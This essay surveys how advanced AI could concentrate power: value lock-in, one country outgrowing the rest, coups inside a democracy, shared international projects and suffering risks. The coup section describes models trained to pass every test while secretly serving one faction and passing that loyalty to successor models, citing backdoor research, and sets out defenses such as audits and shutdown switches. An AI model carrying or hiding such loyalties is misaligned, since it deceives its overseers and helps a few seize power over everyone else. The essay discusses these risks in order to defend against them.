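Digital storage makes this more practical than it sounds. With 11 copies of such a system, a yearly check could replace any copy that disagreed with the majority. The values would then be lost only if at least six copies became corrupted in the same year. If each copy has a 1 percent chance of corruption a year and the failures are independent, the chance of that is less than one in two billion a year. The scheme would fail if an attacker altered all 11 copies together, or if they all shared a flaw from the beginning.

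Finnveden and colleagues conclude that an institution of this kind could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years or longer. They are describing a possibility, and they assume the institution already has enough economic and military power to defeat any opponent. Lock-in could also preserve good things, such as a ban on slavery. But nobody could correct a mistake in the founders' values unless the founders had provided a way to do so.

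A country could gain the dominance that this argument assumes through economic growth. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (January 2026) compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, when the countries that industrialized pulled away from the rest. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether the leading country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through such growth, without attacking anyone.

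At present, two economies that grow at the same rate stay the same relative size. After AGI, output could pay for more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output, so a larger economy might also grow faster. The post uses this equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the time in years, and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. If k is 0.05, a country with an output of 2 initially grows 10 percent a year, and one with an output of 1 grows 5 percent. After five years the larger economy has reached 4 and the smaller 1.33, so the leader is three times as large instead of twice. After nine years it is 11 times as large. At ten years the equation gives the leader infinite output, so it can describe only a limited period.

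Trade complicates this. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if all other countries traded freely among themselves, they would form a larger economy and grow faster. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States and its allies together already have that much. According to the post, AI could get the United States there alone, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. A 25 percent share can't itself rise eightfold, but the figure makes sense if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rises from 1:3 to 8:3.

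*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* treats copying as a more serious objection. Followers can imitate what the leader had to invent, as Japan and China did in the 20th century. AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. An American AI might tell workers in a German factory how to build better robots, and those robots would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that make Americans richer, which many American companies and voters would oppose. A reader's comment on the post's copy on the forum LessWrong replies that leaks would nearly stop once AI systems did the research, because spies would have no human staff to recruit. That may be true of algorithms, but rivals could still copy robots by buying them and taking them apart.

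The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) simulated competition between a leader and a follower thousands of times under different assumptions. The leader had a head start of three months to two years. The two economies moved back toward parity in about 20 percent of runs. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39 to 62 percent of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded.

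These figures reflect Sytsma's assumptions and are not forecasts. One assumption is a number for how a gap in technology affects its own growth, which he drew uniformly from between −0.30 and 0.50. When the number is positive, a wider gap grows faster, as it would in an intelligence explosion. About 62 percent of the range is positive, so most runs assumed a self-widening gap. Such a gap was present in 96 percent of the cases that reached a hundredfold difference.

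The simulations are more informative about what a follower could do. Sytsma let the leader's income reach five times the follower's and then applied strong measures against the leader, such as restricting its chips and infrastructure. The measures prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 percent of cases with one. A follower that waits for clear evidence that it is losing may therefore act too late, and that risk is also a reason for it to act rashly.

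Sytsma acknowledges that even a hundredfold gap would not necessarily let the leader give orders to other countries. The American economy is roughly 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but attacking North Korea is still very dangerous because it has nuclear weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons have less protection. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* warns that nations without their own advanced AI, which would include most American allies, might permanently lose the ability to compete.

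### Seizing power inside the winning country

The people who control a superintelligence could also use it against their own country. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that this could happen even in an established democracy, because AI would let a would-be ruler do without the soldiers, officials and police who might refuse to take part.

The most direct route to a coup would be for a head of state to insist openly that military AI obey them personally, and to justify this as a clear chain of command. Davidson and colleagues note that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces did not intervene, so a plotter would not need to automate the whole army.

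Loyalties could also be hidden. An executive, an engineer or a foreign spy might train a model to behave normally in every test but secretly serve a particular person or group when an opportunity arose. If that model then helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Researchers at Anthropic showed in *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) that the basic mechanism is possible. They trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. Nobody has demonstrated a loyalty that survives for years and across several generations of models, which would be far more complex than this kind of trigger.

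Finally, a small group might have AI that nobody else can use. Its members could get better advice on strategy, hacking, weapons and persuasion than Congress, the courts or the rest of the armed forces. Merging the leading laboratories, as Aschenbrenner expected, would increase this danger, because no domestic competitor would have a comparable system to detect or resist a plot. A successful coup could also make it easier to outgrow other countries, since a ruler with obedient AI could block foreign sales without worrying about companies or voters.

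Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to agree on rules that forbid AI from helping with a coup, and to train models to follow them. Independent auditors would search models for hidden loyalties, and companies would strengthen their security so that no single employee could tamper with a model. Several institutions would have access to the most capable systems, so a congressional committee, for example, could use one to check on the executive branch. Governments could also buy military AI from more than one developer, which would make a single hidden loyalty less dangerous.

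These defenses would be easiest to set up now, while several companies still compete and officials still depend on human staff. The defenses would do little against a government that had already decided to ignore them. Wider access also gives spies more chances to steal the system.

### An American, a Chinese or a shared outcome

The best argument for an American victory is that the United States can correct its mistakes. Voters remove presidents, courts overrule them and newspapers expose them. The country's record as a winner is also encouraging in some cases, such as Japan and western Germany, which it occupied after 1945, helped to rebuild and returned to self-government within about ten years. But the CIA also helped to overthrow elected governments in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954. American institutions protect foreigners much less than they protect Americans, and about 96 percent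 of the world's people can't vote in American elections. The argument also depends on those institutions surviving the victory.

People who would prefer a Chinese victory, or who fear one no more than an American victory, can point to different evidence. The World Bank credits China with lifting nearly 800 million people out of extreme poverty over four decades. China has fought no major war since 1979, promised in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and kept a small arsenal for decades when it could have afforded a larger one. In July 2025 it proposed a global organization for cooperation on AI. China also had the better net rating in the Alliance of Democracies' 2025 survey of about 100 countries, at +14 percent compared with −5 percent for the United States. The survey did not ask which country should have superintelligence.

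Some of China's restraint abroad may reflect weakness, and it has been expanding its nuclear arsenal quickly. Its conduct at home is more revealing, because there the Communist Party already has overwhelming power. The government detained perhaps a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang, and the UN human rights office said in 2022 that these detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. Chinese citizens can't vote the party out or rely on independent courts to restrain it. For anyone worried about lock-in, that is a strong reason to prefer that the United States win, provided American elections still decide who controls the AI.

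A shared project would reduce the need to trust either government. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) warns that after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first AGI project might become a de facto world government, and says it would be better for a coalition of democracies to run it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively proposes a design based on Intelsat, the organization that built the first global satellite communications network. The project's founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

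The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to win most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to train into the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. For those, the United States would have to find almost 15 percent of the votes elsewhere and persuade at least five of the other eight founders. The others could not reach two-thirds without the United States.

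Half of the data centers would be on United States territory, and rules alone would not stop the country from taking them all over. The proposal therefore gives every founder's leaders access to switches that can shut the centers down, and divides the encrypted model among the founders so that no government can use it alone. Countries outside the project would get part of the profits, cheap but restricted access to the AI, and a promise that members would not use it to violate their sovereignty, so long as they stopped training the most advanced models themselves. The draft treaty is also temporary, which would leave room to correct the founders' mistakes. Permanent arrangements would be due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

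Intelsat shows that countries can share a valuable technology under American leadership. It began in 1964 with an American company holding 61 percent, and the American share fell as the organization grew. But the Soviet Union stayed out and started its own network in 1971. Forethought's plan invites China to join, though not as a founder, and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to accept. China's main rival could still control the project from day to day, and China might find this as unattractive as Stalin found the Baruch Plan. A project without China would limit American power but could still provoke a race. A more equal arrangement would be easier for China to accept, but either government could then block decisions in an emergency.

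### The worst outcomes

Some researchers focus on suffering risks, which are outcomes that would involve far more suffering than anything in history. They count the suffering of animals and, if AI systems turn out to be capable of suffering, of digital minds. Their work supports opposite conclusions about whether one dominant power would be safer than several.

A single dominant power would have no rival to threaten or fight. When there are several powers, one might threaten to torture prisoners, or digital minds, unless another surrenders some territory. If the threat fails, a government that wants others to believe its next threat has a reason to carry this one out. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk treats failed bargaining between powerful AI systems as a possible source of catastrophe. Clifton studies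 how AI systems could bargain better, which would reduce the danger without anyone taking over the world.

The opposite argument begins with the character of the ruler. In *Reducing Long-Term Risks from Malevolent Actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann examine leaders with sadistic or psychopathic traits, using Hitler, Stalin and Mao as examples. They think such people are unusually likely to seek power and that advanced AI could help them keep it permanently. Rivals have sometimes ended extreme cruelty. The Allies defeated Nazi Germany, Vietnam overthrew the Khmer Rouge in 1979 and Tanzania drove out Idi Amin the same year. If there were only one great power, no rival would be strong enough to do this to it. A sincere fanatic who believed heretics deserved endless punishment could be just as dangerous as a sadist.

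Suppose that any ruler has a 5 percent chance of being extremely cruel. If one ruler controls the world, there is a 5 percent chance that everyone lives under a cruel ruler. If ten independent rulers control a tenth each, the chance that at least one is cruel is 40 percent, but the expected share of the world under a cruel ruler is still 5 percent. The number of rulers changes the expected amount of suffering only if the rulers affect one another. Several powers are safer than one if they restrain the cruel ones or offer their victims somewhere to flee, and more dangerous if their threats and wars cause additional suffering.

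The argument for a single power also assumes that its dominance is complete and that nobody carries out terrible threats on the way to it. The argument against a single power assumes that other powers would act against a cruel one, but they often haven't. In 1994, for example, foreign governments mostly did not intervene to stop the genocide in Rwanda. The 5 percent may also differ between the two cases, because the winner of a ruthless contest for world power is unlikely to be a typical leader.

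A shared project might avoid both dangers by ending the rivalry between countries while dividing control among several governments. This would work only if each government could stop the others from using the AI cruelly, and none could use that power to make threats of its own.
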